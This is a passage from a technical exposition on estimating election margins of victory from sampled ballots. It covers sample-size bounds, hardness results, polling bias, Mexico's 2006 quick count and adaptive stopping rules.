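| Scoring rules | gap in points, divided by α₁ | M to 2M | 1/3 | (12/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | 8,854 |
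| Bucklin | repaired minimum | M to 2M | 1/3 | (12/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | 8,854 |
| Maximin | gap in maximin scores | 2M to 4M | 1/3 | (24/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | 17,707 |
| Copeland | Γ | M/8 to M | 7/9 | (96/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | 70,827 |

These sample sizes do not depend on the number of voters and grow only logarithmically with the number of candidates, but their constants are large. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the Copeland formula requires about 5.5 million draws, so counting every ballot would be less work in an election with a million votes. As with plurality, much of the excess comes from using a Chernoff bound where Hoeffding's inequality is stronger. For approval voting, Hoeffding's inequality reduces the sample from 8,854 votes to 369.

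For the related problem of naming the winner, Dey and Bhattacharyya prove that the necessary sample size under Borda, approval, maximin and Bucklin grows in proportion to log m, even when the margin is known to be at least εn.

### Why sampling works when exact computation is hard

Xia proved that deciding whether M is at most a given number is NP-complete for both maximin and Copeland. No known fast algorithm computes M exactly for these rules, even from all the ballots, but a sampler can quickly estimate it from a few thousand.

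The difficulty lies in choosing which ballots to change. Xia's proof for maximin starts from an NP-complete puzzle in which one must pick q/3 triples from a list so that together they contain each of q items exactly once. The candidates are the q items, the current winner and a challenger. Each triple becomes a ballot that ranks the challenger above the three items in it and below all the others. Moving the challenger to the top of such a ballot therefore helps the challenger against every item except those three. Xia sets the pairwise leads so that the challenger can catch the winner with q/3 changed ballots only if, for each item, at most one of the changes fails to help against it. The chosen triples then cannot overlap, so they solve the puzzle. A fast way to compute M would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

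The bracketing method uses only the pairwise leads, which are easy to count or estimate, and does not work out which ballots to change. In return, its error can be as large as a factor of b/a, which is 2 for maximin and 8 for Copeland with eight candidates. Allowing this error, rather than sampling, is what makes fast computation possible, since Xia had already given fast algorithms with the same factors that use all the votes. For instant-runoff voting, Xia shows that no fast algorithm can achieve even a factor of 2 unless P = NP.

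The hardness proofs also require the number of candidates m to grow without limit. If m is fixed, there are m! possible rankings, and the number of ways to move ballots among them grows only polynomially with n.

For small m, a sampler willing to do that computation can avoid the relative error by scaling the sample up to an imaginary electorate of n ballots in the same proportions and computing its margin. If changing at most εn ballots would turn the real electorate into the imaginary one, the additive guarantee holds with c = 0 under any rule that treats all ballots alike. When the two electorates have the same winner, their margins differ by at most εn, because one way to change the outcome of either is to turn it into the other and then change that one's outcome. When they have different winners, both margins are at most εn, because turning either into the other changes the winner.

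How many ballots this takes depends on how well a sample reproduces the shares of all m! rankings. By the kind of argument behind the baseline bound for plurality, it is enough to sample

ℓ = (½√(m!) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))²/ε²

ballots, apart from rounding. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,574 ballots for four candidates and 4,893 for five. Dey and Narahari's formula gives 8,290 for a five-candidate Borda election and still leaves a relative error of a third. With eight candidates, however, this approach needs more than a million ballots. The bracketing method is therefore most useful when there are many candidates, or when the exact computation would take too long.

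### When a sample cannot name the winner

Micha and Shah, in *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, drop the minimum margin that Dey and Bhattacharyya require for naming a winner. They ask how likely a scoring rule applied to a random sample, drawn without replacement, is to reproduce the full ranking of candidates that a scoring rule gives for the whole electorate. Suppose there are at least seven candidates, and either the number of voters or the number of sampled votes is odd, but not both. Then for every scoring rule except plurality and veto (under which the candidate with the fewest last-place votes wins), there is an electorate for which this probability is zero, even if the sample omits only one ballot.

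Predicting only the winner does not rescue the Borda count. One of Micha and Shah's constructions, with 101 voters and four candidates, looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 | A, C, B, D |
| 50 | D, B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, D, B |

C wins with 153 points, ahead of A with 152, D with 151 and B with 150. C beats both A and D in a sample only if the sample contains the last ballot and equal numbers of the other two kinds, which makes its size odd. C is therefore never the sole winner in a sample with an even number of ballots, and every sample of 100 ballots produces a tie for first place.

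The margin of victory here is one vote, and each of those samples gives an estimated margin of zero. Micha and Shah's negative results come from borderline elections like this one, so they don't contradict the mixed guarantee.

Typical elections may be easier or harder to predict, depending on how much voters agree. Micha and Shah simulated elections with 1,000 voters and five candidates. When each ballot was a noisy copy of a single underlying ranking, 3 percent of the ballots were enough to predict the full ranking with at least 98 percent accuracy under every rule they tried. The same share of ballots gave at most 4 percent accuracy when voters' rankings were completely random.

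Iceland and colleagues did a similar study of instant-runoff voting in 2024, predicting only the winner. They prove that if the sample is a fixed fraction of a large electorate, the chance of getting the right winner can be as low as 1/m!, or 1 in 120 for five candidates. They also show that every sample of at least (m − 1)(n − 2M) + 1 ballots gives the right winner. With three candidates, a million votes and a margin of 300,000, that is 800,001 ballots, so requiring certainty instead of allowing a small failure probability can greatly increase the sample size.

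Real elections were much more predictable than these worst cases. Iceland and colleagues drew repeated samples from 275 elections with between 143 and 39,401 votes each, and compared nine voting rules as predictors of the instant-runoff winner. On average, instant-runoff voting was among the best predictors even for small samples, and its accuracy rose with the sample size. Results differed in simulated elections. In one set with 100 voters each, a rule called Plurality Veto, in which voters take turns striking votes from candidates' first-choice totals, correctly predicted the instant-runoff winner from five ballots 97 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for instant-runoff voting. But on the real ballots from the American Psychological Association, Berkeley's city council and Alaska's House of Representatives, Plurality Veto was on average the worst predictor.

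## Why a small margin is costly to estimate

Every sample size above contains the factor 1/ε². Sharper inequalities reduce the constant in front of it. No method can remove the factor itself, because an accurate estimate of the margin would distinguish a tied election from a narrowly decided one, and samples from the two look almost the same.

### A tie and a near-tie

Suppose a method meets the mixed guarantee (c, ε, δ) in every plurality election, and consider two elections, each with n votes and two candidates. One is a tie, with M = 0. Under some definitions a tie has a margin of one vote, which makes no difference here. In the other, candidate A wins with a relative margin just above 2ε/(1 − c).

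With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at most εn if the sample came from the tied election, and at least (1 − c)M − εn if it came from the election that A wins. The second bound is greater than εn because M is greater than 2εn/(1 − c). Checking whether the estimate exceeds εn therefore shows which election the sample came from, with probability of error at most δ in either case.

With a million votes, ε = 0.01 and c = 0, the two results are 500,000–500,000 and roughly 520,000–480,000, and an estimate of 10,000 votes is the dividing line between them. With c = 1/3 the guarantee is looser, so the near-tie must be about 530,000–470,000 for the argument to work.

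A drawn vote is for A with probability 1/2 in the tied election and 1/2 + η in the other, where η is the relative margin. So the method needs at least as many votes as it takes to tell a fair coin from a coin with bias η.

This argument doesn't depend on how the method computes its estimate, so unlimited computing time would not help. Dey and Narahari also point out that the argument covers every voting rule that is the same as plurality when there are only two candidates. These include scoring rules, approval voting, Bucklin, maximin, Copeland and instant-runoff voting.

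### How little each vote reveals

Someone who starts with even odds on the two elections can update them after each sampled vote. A vote for A multiplies the odds that A won by 1 + 2η, and a vote for B multiplies them by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.02, these factors are 1.04 and 0.96. One vote for each candidate therefore barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.9984.

If the election is tied, the logarithm of the odds favoring a bias of η over a tie falls by an average of −½ ln(1 − 4η²) per vote, or about 2η² when η is small. This average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information one sampled vote provides. For η = 0.02 it is 0.0008, so after 1,000 votes the evidence typically favors a tie by odds of only about 2.2 to 1. Because the information is roughly proportional to η², detecting a bias half as large takes about four times as many votes.

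An inequality that Bretagnolle and Huber published in 1978 turns this into a limit on every possible test. In the version that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives, the test's two error probabilities (calling a tie a win and calling a win a tie) add up to at least about 0.69 exp(−2η²ℓ). If neither may exceed δ, then

ℓ ≥ ln(0.346/δ) / (2η²),

apart from a small correction when η is large. At δ = 0.05 this is about 0.97/η² votes. In the other direction, a simple test draws ℓ votes and declares A the winner if A's share is above 1/2 + η/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(1/δ)/η² votes are enough for it, or about 6/η² at δ = 0.05. The true requirement is therefore of the order of ln(1/δ)/η².

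Setting η = 2ε/(1 − c) gives a lower bound for estimating the margin:

ℓ ≥ (1 − c)²/(8ε²) · ln(0.346/δ).

For c = 0, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, any method needs a sample of at least about 2,400 votes, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that 18,445 are enough. A better method or analysis could therefore reduce the sample by a factor of at most eight.

These calculations assume that the draws are independent. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994) showed in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* that, in a large electorate, a sampler cannot do better by using the ballots already read to choose the next one. Their sampler reads entries from a long list of zeros and ones, which can represent numbered ballots for B and A respectively. They compare a list whose share of ones is 1/2 + ε with a list whose share is 1/2 − ε, both in random order. Because the order is random, every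 unread position is as good as any other, and the sampler can use only the number of ones it has found.

It remains to work out how often that number misleads. Canetti and colleagues show that, in a list with more ones than zeros, a sample of ℓ entries has fewer ones than zeros with probability greater than exp(−4ε²ℓ)/(8e√π). Since δ cannot be smaller than this,

ℓ ≥ (1/(4ε²)) · ln(1/(8e√π δ)).

The proof applies when ε is at most 1/8, δ is at most 1/6, and the sample is no larger than a quarter of the square root of the list's length.

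### The 2015 lower bound

Dey and Narahari combined this result with the argument about a tie and a near-tie. Their theorem states that any method meeting the mixed guarantee needs at least

(1 − c)²/(36ε²) · ln(1/(8e√π δ))

votes. The 36 is 4 × 3², because their near-tie has a relative margin of about 3ε/(1 − c), larger than the argument needs. The proof contains a slip: it gives the winner's share as about 1/2 + 6ε/(1 − c), but a winner with a share of 1/2 + γ already has a relative margin of γ. Replacing the 6 with a 3 gives the theorem as stated.

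The theorem shows how the sample size must grow, since neither 1/ε² nor ln(1/δ) can be improved for a fixed value of c below 1, but its numerical bound is very weak. The constant 8e√π is about 38.5, so the logarithm is negative once δ exceeds 0.026, and the bound gives no information at the usual 95 percent confidence level (δ = 0.05). For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and c = 0, it gives a minimum of three votes. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a minimum of 41, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that 265 are enough.

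The factor (1 − c)² appears because the guarantee becomes easier to meet as c grows. At c = 1 the allowed error is M + εn, so an estimate of zero, whose error is exactly M, always meets the guarantee without reading any votes. For Copeland with eight candidates, Dey and Narahari's method has c = 7/9. The factor is then 4/81, so the lower bound is about a twentieth of its value at c = 0.

A fixed sample size also cannot keep the error within a fixed number of votes as the electorate grows. An error of 1,000 votes is 1 percent of an electorate of 100,000 but only 0.001 percent of one of 100 million, so the tolerance ε must shrink as n rises.

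### What small margins cost

If the true winner of a two-candidate election has a share of 1/2 + γ, a sampler names the winner correctly when that candidate's sampled share is above one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) votes are enough for this to happen with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating M to within 20 percent takes more votes because the sampled share must be within 0.2γ of the true share, which raises the sample size to ln(2/δ)/(2(0.2γ)²). The table gives both sample sizes for 95 percent confidence and draws with replacement.

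| Relative margin | Result with a million votes | Votes to name the winner | Votes to estimate M within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 550,000–450,000 | 600 | 18,000 |
| 0.5% | 505,000–495,000 | 60,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.05% | 500,500–499,500 | 6 million | 184 million |

A margin one-tenth as large requires sampling a hundred times as many votes. At any given margin, estimating M to within 20 percent takes about 31 times as many votes as identifying the winner. The 20 percent tolerance accounts for a factor of 25, and the remaining factor arises because an estimate can be too high as well as too low.

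The normal approximation that pollsters use would roughly halve every figure in the table. The argument about information limits how much further any method could reduce the sample needed to name the winner. The two elections to distinguish are now a win for A by γ and a win for B by γ, and one draw gives about 8γ² of information. Any method therefore needs at least 97 votes for a relative margin of 5 percent, and at least about 10,000 and 1 million for the smaller margins. These minimums are a sixth of the numbers in the table.

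Both columns assume that the sampler has a good idea of γ before starting, which is seldom true.

### When the sample is a large part of the electorate

Some of these samples are larger than the electorate in the example. That is possible only with replacement. Without it, the uncertainty comes entirely from the unread ballots and disappears when none are left. The standard error of A's sampled share in a near-even race falls from 1/(2√ℓ) to

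(1/(2√ℓ)) · √(1 − ℓ/n),

and statisticians call the second factor the finite-population correction. If a calculation with replacement calls for ℓ₀ votes, the corrected sample size is about

ℓ = ℓ₀/(1 + ℓ₀/n).

With a million votes and a relative margin of 5 percent, the correction makes no practical difference to the sample needed to name the winner, and it reduces the 18,000 votes needed to estimate M by only about 300. At a relative margin of 0.5 percent, it reduces the sample for naming the winner from 60,000 votes to about 56,500, and the sample for estimating M from 1.8 million to 648,000. At 0.05 percent, the corrected sample sizes are 857,000 and 994,600, so sampling saves little over a full count.

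The correction also shows which margins are too small for sampling to save much. Suppose the sampler reads a share f of the ballots. The estimated margin, in votes, then has a standard error of about (√n/2) · √((1 − f)/f). If the true margin is r√n votes, naming the winner with 95 percent confidence requires, by the normal approximation,

f = 1/(1 + 1.48r²).

This formula contains r but not n, so when the margin equals √n, the sampler must read about 40 percent of all ballots, however large the electorate is. That is 400,000 ballots for a margin of 1,000 votes in a million, and 40 million for a margin of 10,000 in a hundred million. The share falls to 0.7 percent for a margin of 10√n and rises to 98.5 percent for a margin of √n/10.

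Chance alone would produce margins near √n. If every voter in a two-candidate election tossed a fair coin to choose, the average margin would be about 0.4√n. Identifying the winner at that margin would require reading 81 percent of the ballots.

### Samples that are not uniform

Sampling more votes reduces the error only if every vote is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose A wins by 510,000 to 490,000, but A's supporters are slightly less willing to answer a pollster, so exactly half of the answers favour A. The poll looks like a tie, and a larger poll makes the tie look more certain. Now suppose instead that B wins by 510,000 to 490,000 and B's supporters are the reluctant ones. The answers again split evenly, so no method can determine the winner from them, however large the sample.

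The usual measure of such a distortion is the total variation distance τ, the largest gap, over all groups of voters, between a group's share of the electorate and the chance that a draw comes from that group. In the example, τ is 0.01, the same as the relative margin. If τ is larger than the relative margin, the loser may even lead in the sample. A margin below τ may therefore be impossible to resolve, although a distortion of that size can be harmless, for instance if it affects both candidates' supporters equally.

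If the margin is larger than τ, the sampler can still name the winner but needs more votes. A distortion of τ can lower the winner's chance of being drawn by at most τ and raise the runner-up's by at most τ, so it reduces the relative margin by at most τ. For a plurality election whose relative margin is at least ε, Dey and colleagues prove that

ℓ = 3/(ε − τ)² · ln(2/δ)

votes are enough. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, that is about 28,000 votes for a perfectly uniform sample, 111,000 if τ = 0.01, and 11 million if τ = 0.019. The sampler also has to know an upper limit for τ, which the sample itself does not provide.

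The same reasoning applies to estimating the margin. A distortion of τ can move the estimate by τn votes, so sampling error must stay within the remaining ε − τ of the tolerance. If τ exceeds ε, no sample size can achieve the additive guarantee.

Dominitz and Manski combine the two sources of error into a total margin of error, the square root of the largest possible mean square error (variance plus squared bias). For a near-even race and a bias of up to 2 percentage points, this is about 2.5 points with 1,000 respondents, 2.1 with 10,000 and 2.0 with a million. Beyond the first few thousand respondents, spending more on a larger sample barely reduces the total error.

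Under stricter conditions, a sampler can remove part of the bias. *Bias Reduction for Sum Estimation* (Eden, Houen and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each item's chance of selection is within a factor of 1 ± β of a known value. In an election with β = 0.1, every voter's chance of being drawn would be within 10 percent of 1/n, and the ordinary estimate of A's votes could be off by as much as βn, or 10 percent of the electorate.

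Their method uses repeat draws of the same voter. Suppose one voter's chance of selection is (1 + α)/n. In an estimate based on single draws, this voter counts on average as 1 + α votes instead of one. In an estimate based on pairs of draws that hit the same voter, the average weight is (1 + α)². Doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second gives the voter a weight of

2(1 + α) − (1 + α)² = 1 − α².

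A voter who is 10 percent too likely to be drawn counts as 0.99 votes instead of 1.1. Using groups of up to k repeat draws reduces the largest possible bias from βn to βᵏn.

But repeats are rare in a large electorate, so the sample has to be big. To estimate A's votes to within εn with probability 2/3, Eden and colleagues' method needs a number of draws proportional to n^(1−1/k)/ε^(2/k), where k is the smallest whole number for which βᵏ is at most ε. With a million voters and β = 0.1, setting ε = 0.01 gives k = 2, and the expression equals 100,000. Setting ε = 0.001 gives k = 3, and the expression equals a million, the size of the whole electorate. Eden and colleagues prove that no method can use far fewer draws.

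Opinion polls do not meet these conditions. A pollster would have to interview people repeatedly and record who they were, and each person's chance of selection would have to be within 10 percent of 1/n, but a person who always refuses has no chance of selection. Eden and colleagues show why a small total variation distance from uniform cannot replace this requirement. If a small group of voters contains all of a candidate's supporters, a sampling distribution can omit that group and still be close to uniform by this measure. The sample then contains no information about how many supporters the candidate has.

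### How far off polls are

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues measured the distortion in practice in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*. They compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They measured error in the Republican's share of the two-party vote, so a one-point error in that share is also a one-point error in the relative margin when the poll has the correct candidate ahead.

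The root mean square error was about 3.5 points, twice what most of the reported margins of error implied. A uniform random sample of only about 200 people would have the same typical error. Results differed by office:

| Office | Root mean square error | Expected from random sampling | Results inside the 95% interval | Average bias shared by an election's polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% | 1.2 points |
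| Senator | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% | 2.3 points |

The last column matters most for estimating small margins. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the error common to all polls of an election from the scatter among them. The common error corresponds to τ because averaging more polls doesn't change it. Senate polls typically share a bias of about 2 points, so an average of any number of them is about as accurate as one uniform sample of 400 people.

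They suggest that pollsters make similar mistakes because they miss the same hard-to-reach groups and use similar methods to predict who will vote. Errors are also correlated across contests in the same state, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50 for different pairs of offices. The average response rate fell from 36 percent in 1998 to 9 percent in 2012, but the shared bias showed no consistent trend, perhaps because pollsters' adjustments made up for the loss.

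Some of this apparent error may be real change in opinion, since even a perfect poll will differ from the result if voters later change their minds. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) argues that models which allow only simple trends in opinion exaggerate polling error, especially in the 2008 swing states and some 2016 contests. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' model assumes a simple trend, but they found that polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as those taken a week before. Late changes of mind are therefore unlikely to explain most of the error in their data.

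More recent polls have done better, but not well enough to measure a small margin. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2025) reviewed 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaigns. The polls missed the two-party lead by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 points in 2020. Because the relative margin is half the lead, the 2024 polls missed it by about 1.7 points.

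The polls overstated Democrats' leads by 2.7 points on average, so even in what AAPOR calls a good year for polling, bias alone could hide a lead of that size. Pollsters can't easily correct for this bias because its direction is hard to predict. It favoured Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024 but was close to zero in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, and since the 1930s polls have underestimated each party about equally often.

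### Quick counts

A quick count avoids many of these problems by using votes instead of interviews. On election night, the organisers collect the official tallies from a random sample of polling stations and use them to estimate the national result. Voters can't refuse to answer or change their minds, because they have already voted.

Mexico's electoral authority ran a quick count for the presidential election of July 2006, in which Felipe Calderón and Andrés Manuel López Obrador each had a little over 35 percent of the vote. It divided the country into 481 groups by electoral district and by whether an area was urban, then sampled 7,636 of about 130,500 polling stations. By 10:15 that night it had results from 7,263 of them, and Calderón was ahead, but the authority announced only that it could not identify a winner. Calderón's lead in the later district tallies was about 0.6 percentage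 points, a relative margin of about 0.3 percent.

About 53,000 votes drawn one at a time from the whole country would have been enough to name the winner with 95 percent confidence, according to the normal approximation. The quick count covered well over a million votes, but they came in batches from individual polling stations. People who vote at the same station tend to live near one another and have similar views, so 300 votes from one station give much less information about the country than 300 votes from 300 stations.

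The missing stations could also have biased the estimate. They made up about 5 percent of the sample. If Calderón's lead there had differed by 12 points from his lead elsewhere, leaving them out would have shifted the estimate by 0.6 points. Differences of that size were common in Mexico. According to the quick count, Calderón led by about 28 points in one of the country's five electoral regions, and López Obrador led by about 21 points in another.

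The authority had also agreed in advance to name a winner only if the confidence intervals for the two leading candidates were at least 0.6 points apart. Calderón's lead in the district tallies was only about 0.58 points, so even a sample large enough to shrink both intervals to almost zero width would not have met the condition.

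## Multiplicative error when the margin is not known in advance

A multiplicative guarantee requires an estimate within εM of M, which amounts to an additive guarantee with tolerance εγ. For two candidates, Hoeffding's inequality then gives the sample size

ℓ = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²γ²).

With a relative margin of γ = 1 percent, ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample of about 295,000 votes. But it contains γ, which the sampler is trying to estimate. A sampler who guesses that γ is 2 percent will draw 74,000 votes, which guarantees an estimate only to within half of the true margin. A guess of 0.5 percent leads to a sample of 1.2 million votes, four times as many as necessary.

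### Tightening the accuracy until it fits

In their paper on district elections, Dey and colleagues give a way out that works for any election with an additive estimator, meaning a method that can estimate the relative margin to within any chosen accuracy a. It runs the estimator at finer and finer accuracies and stops when the estimate is large compared with the accuracy:

1. In round i, set the accuracy to a = 1/(1 + ε)^i and the failure probability to δ/2^i.
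2. Run the additive estimator with these settings to get an estimate e of the relative margin.
3. If e is at least (1 + 1/ε)a, stop and return e. Otherwise start the next round.
4. If the accuracy reaches a single vote and the search still has not stopped, return a margin of one vote.

For ε = 0.25, the search stops when the estimate is at least five times the accuracy.

If e is within a of γ and e ≥ (1 + 1/ε)a, then γ ≥ e − a ≥ a/ε. So a ≤ εγ, and the estimate is off by at most εγ, or εM votes.

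The failure probabilities δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate in every round is within that round's accuracy a of the relative margin γ. Then the search must stop by the time a falls to εγ/(1 + 2ε), because the estimate is at least γ − a, which is at least (1 + 1/ε)a. For ε = 0.25, this value of a is γ/6.

Step 4 has a small flaw. If ε = 0.25 and the true margin is two or three votes, accurate estimates never reach the threshold, so the search returns a margin of one vote, which is outside the guaranteed error range. Counting all the ballots at that point fixes this and takes far less work than sampling to an accuracy of one vote.

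Raising the threshold to (1 + (1 + c)/ε)a also adapts the search to rules such as Borda and maximin, whose estimators have a mixed guarantee with c = 1/3. The same reasoning then shows that the final estimate is within (c + ε)M of M.

### What the search costs in a single election

In a single two-candidate election, it is cheaper to halve the accuracy in each round, so that a = 1/2^i, and to set the round's failure probability to δ/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities also add up to δ, but they shrink only about as fast as 1/i². The sampler can keep the votes from earlier rounds, because adding up failure probabilities does not require the rounds to be independent. The total cost is therefore the sample size of the last round,

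ℓ = ln(2i(i + 1)/δ) / (2a²).

Halving can overshoot the necessary accuracy by a factor of at most two, so the final a is greater than εγ/(2(1 + 2ε)). Substituting this gives

ℓ < (2(1 + 2ε)²/(ε²γ²)) · ln(2i(i + 1)/δ).

The number of rounds i is roughly the base-2 logarithm of 1/(εγ), so the factor i(i + 1) adds about 2 ln ln(1/(εγ)) to the logarithm. The cost is therefore of the order of

(1/(ε²γ²)) · (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/(εγ))).

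This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The average sample size is of the same order, because a search that doesn't stop by the last round the bound allows will almost certainly stop in the next one. With ε = 0.25, it would continue past that next round only if the estimate were off by more than seven times the target accuracy.

The table shows the later rounds for ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.05.

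| Round | Accuracy a | Votes sampled so far | Search stops if the estimate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.78% | 63,000 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 261,000 | 1.95% |
| 9 | 0.195% | 1.07 million | 0.98% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 4.40 million | 0.49% |

If the true relative margin is 1 percent, the search has almost no chance of stopping before round nine. The threshold in that round is just below the true margin, so the search stops there in about 69 percent of cases, after 1.1 million votes. In the other 31 percent, it continues to round ten and needs 4.4 million. The average is about 2.1 million votes, seven times the 295,000 needed when the margin is known.

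Dey and colleagues' version needs more votes because it takes smaller steps. It treats the additive estimator as a black box and draws a new sample in every round. When the allowed error shrinks by a factor of only 1 + ε at a time, about 1/(2ε) rounds are nearly as large as the last one, so the total is larger than the last round by a factor proportional to 1/ε. The failure probability δ/2^i increases the sample size further, because the logarithm of 2^i grows in proportion to i and the number of rounds is about (1/ε) ln(1/(εγ)). In the example, the search would most likely stop in round 28. That round alone takes 3.1 million votes, and all 28 together take 8.1 million. Halving the allowed error each round takes a total of 1.4 million votes through round nine, even if every round draws a new sample.

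### Why a tie requires a full count

In an exact tie the true relative margin is zero, so an estimate within *a* of it can never reach 5*a*. The search continues through its last round unless an unlucky sample stops it earlier with a wrong answer.

No other method can avoid this. For a tied election, the multiplicative guarantee requires an estimate of zero. Changing any one ballot from B to A, or from A to B, makes the margin one vote, so an estimate of zero is no longer acceptable. The sampler can tell the two elections apart only by reading the changed ballot. If it may give a wrong estimate for each election with probability at most δ, it must read that ballot with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This holds for every ballot, so in a tied election the sampler must read, on average, at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of the ballots, or 90 percent for δ = 0.05.

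A full count can be the better choice even when the margin is not tiny. In an election with a million votes and a margin of 10,000, round nine requires more draws than there are votes. Sampling without replacement and using Serfling's inequality reduces this number to about 518,000, but if the search doesn't stop there, it has to read most of the remaining ballots. The search saves much more work in an electorate of 100 million.

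### Farrell's theorem

Part of the extra cost is unavoidable. In 1964, R. H. Farrell studied tests that read one observation after another and decide for themselves when to stop. In one case that Farrell's theorem covers, the observations follow a bell curve with mean Δ and variance 1, and the test must decide whether Δ is positive or negative, with error probability at most δ however small the gap Δ is. If the test's designer knew the size of the gap, a number of observations proportional to 1/Δ² would be enough. *A nonasymptotic law of iterated logarithm for general M-estimators* (2019) restates Farrell's result for designers who do not know it. For some gaps arbitrarily close to zero, the average number of observations is at least about

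(2 − 4δ) · (1/Δ²) · ln ln(1/Δ²).

Farrell's theorem also covers many other kinds of data whose distribution depends on a single unknown number, including draws with only two possible values, such as votes for A or B. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) extends the result to data whose distribution follows no fixed formula, such as arbitrary measurements between 0 and 1. It also shows that the extra factor is usually needed. In a series of gaps, each about e times smaller than the last, nearly all require a number of observations of the order in Farrell's theorem.

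A test needs more observations when the gap is not known in advance because its permitted error probability must cover all possible gaps. Suppose a test detects each of N different gaps quickly. Smaller gaps take longer to detect, so each gap has its own range of likely stopping times. In a tied election, the test could stop in any of these ranges by chance, and every such stop would be an error. The probabilities of these N errors must sum to at most the permitted error probability, so most of them can be only about 1/N of it. Making an error N times rarer takes about ln N/Δ² more observations. If each gap is 1/e times the previous one, the gaps reach Δ after about ln(1/Δ) steps, so N is about ln(1/Δ) and the test needs about ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ² more observations.

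Estimating a margin with a multiplicative guarantee poses the same difficulty, because the estimate must be zero in a tie and positive otherwise. The halving search splits its allowed error probability δ over the rounds in the same way. In the example, this raises the logarithm in the sample size from 3.7 to 8.2 in round nine, which more than doubles the number of votes sampled.

The double logarithm grows slowly. When Δ falls from 1 percent to 0.0001 percent, ln ln(1/Δ²) rises by only about 50 percent, while 1/Δ² rises by a factor of 100 million.

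Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with the number of votes needed when the gap is fixed, a case for which Abraham Wald found the optimal test in the 1940s. When the relative margin is 1 percent, a test that rules out a tie with at most a 5 percent chance of error needs at least 15,000 votes on average, even if it was designed for that margin. This minimum grows with ln(1/δ) as the permitted chance of error δ shrinks, whereas Farrell's factor appears when δ stays fixed and the gap shrinks.

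### Letting the data decide when to stop

The halving search is an example of adaptive sampling, in which the data determine the sample size. *Adaptive sampling methods for scaling up knowledge discovery algorithms* (Domingo, Gavaldà and Watanabe, 2001) develops such methods for mining very large databases. Its algorithms stop once they have enough data for a reliable conclusion, so easy cases finish early. If the relative margin were 20 percent instead of 1 percent, the halving search would stop after about 3,600 votes, even if the sampler did not know beforehand that the race was lopsided.

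In 2000, Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross published an efficient method for estimating the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1. In an election, it can estimate one candidate's share of the vote with multiplicative error. Its simplest form fixes the number of votes for the candidate instead of the sample size. To estimate the share to within 10 percent of its value with 95 percent confidence, the sampler draws votes until 1,167 are for the candidate, then divides 1,167 by the number of draws. That takes about 11,700 draws if the share is 10 percent and 117,000 if it is 1 percent. The sampler does not need to know the share in advance, because the relative error depends almost entirely on the number of votes for the candidate.

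This rule does not work for a margin, because votes for B cancel votes for A. A sample lead of 1,167 votes could come from a few thousand draws in a landslide or from more than a million in a close race, and it estimates the margin much less precisely in the close race. Knowing A's share to within 10 percent of its value does not help either, since a share of 51 percent could then be estimated as anything from about 46 to 56 percent.

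Dagum and his colleagues' full algorithm makes a rough estimate of the mean, uses it to estimate the variance, and then draws a sample of the right size for the desired precision. They proved that no method can reduce the number of draws by more than a constant factor. The same plan works for margins, but it needs only the first and last steps because the variance of a vote in a close two-candidate race is already known. The sampler can run the halving search with failure probability δ/2 until the estimate e is at least 2a, which shows that γ is at least e − a. A new sample with accuracy ε(e − a) and failure probability δ/2 then gives the final estimate.

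Using two stages helps most when ε is small. For a relative margin of 1 percent, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a sampler who knows the margin needs 7.4 million votes. The ordinary halving search nearly always continues to round twelve and uses 73 million, while the two-stage version typically needs about 24 million. In the two-stage version, the double logarithm affects only the number of votes needed to find the rough size of the margin, which does not depend on ε.

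### Confidence sequences

A search in rounds samples more votes than necessary when an estimate narrowly misses the threshold, because the next check comes only after the sample has quadrupled. Checking after every vote would avoid this, but an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval limits the chance of missing the true margin to 5 percent only at a single sample size chosen in advance. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19 percent, and if checking continues forever, a miss is certain.

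A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee still holds if the sampler checks the interval after each vote and stops for any reason.

In 2020, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proposed a simple way to construct a confidence sequence, called the prior-posterior ratio (PPR). For each possible value q of A's share, the sampler calculates how probable the observed votes would be if A's share were q, then averages this probability over all shares from 0 to 1. The ratio of the average to the probability under q measures the evidence against q. If q is the true share, the ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ dollars. The sampler therefore rules out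 every q whose ratio reaches 1/δ, and the remaining values form the confidence sequence.

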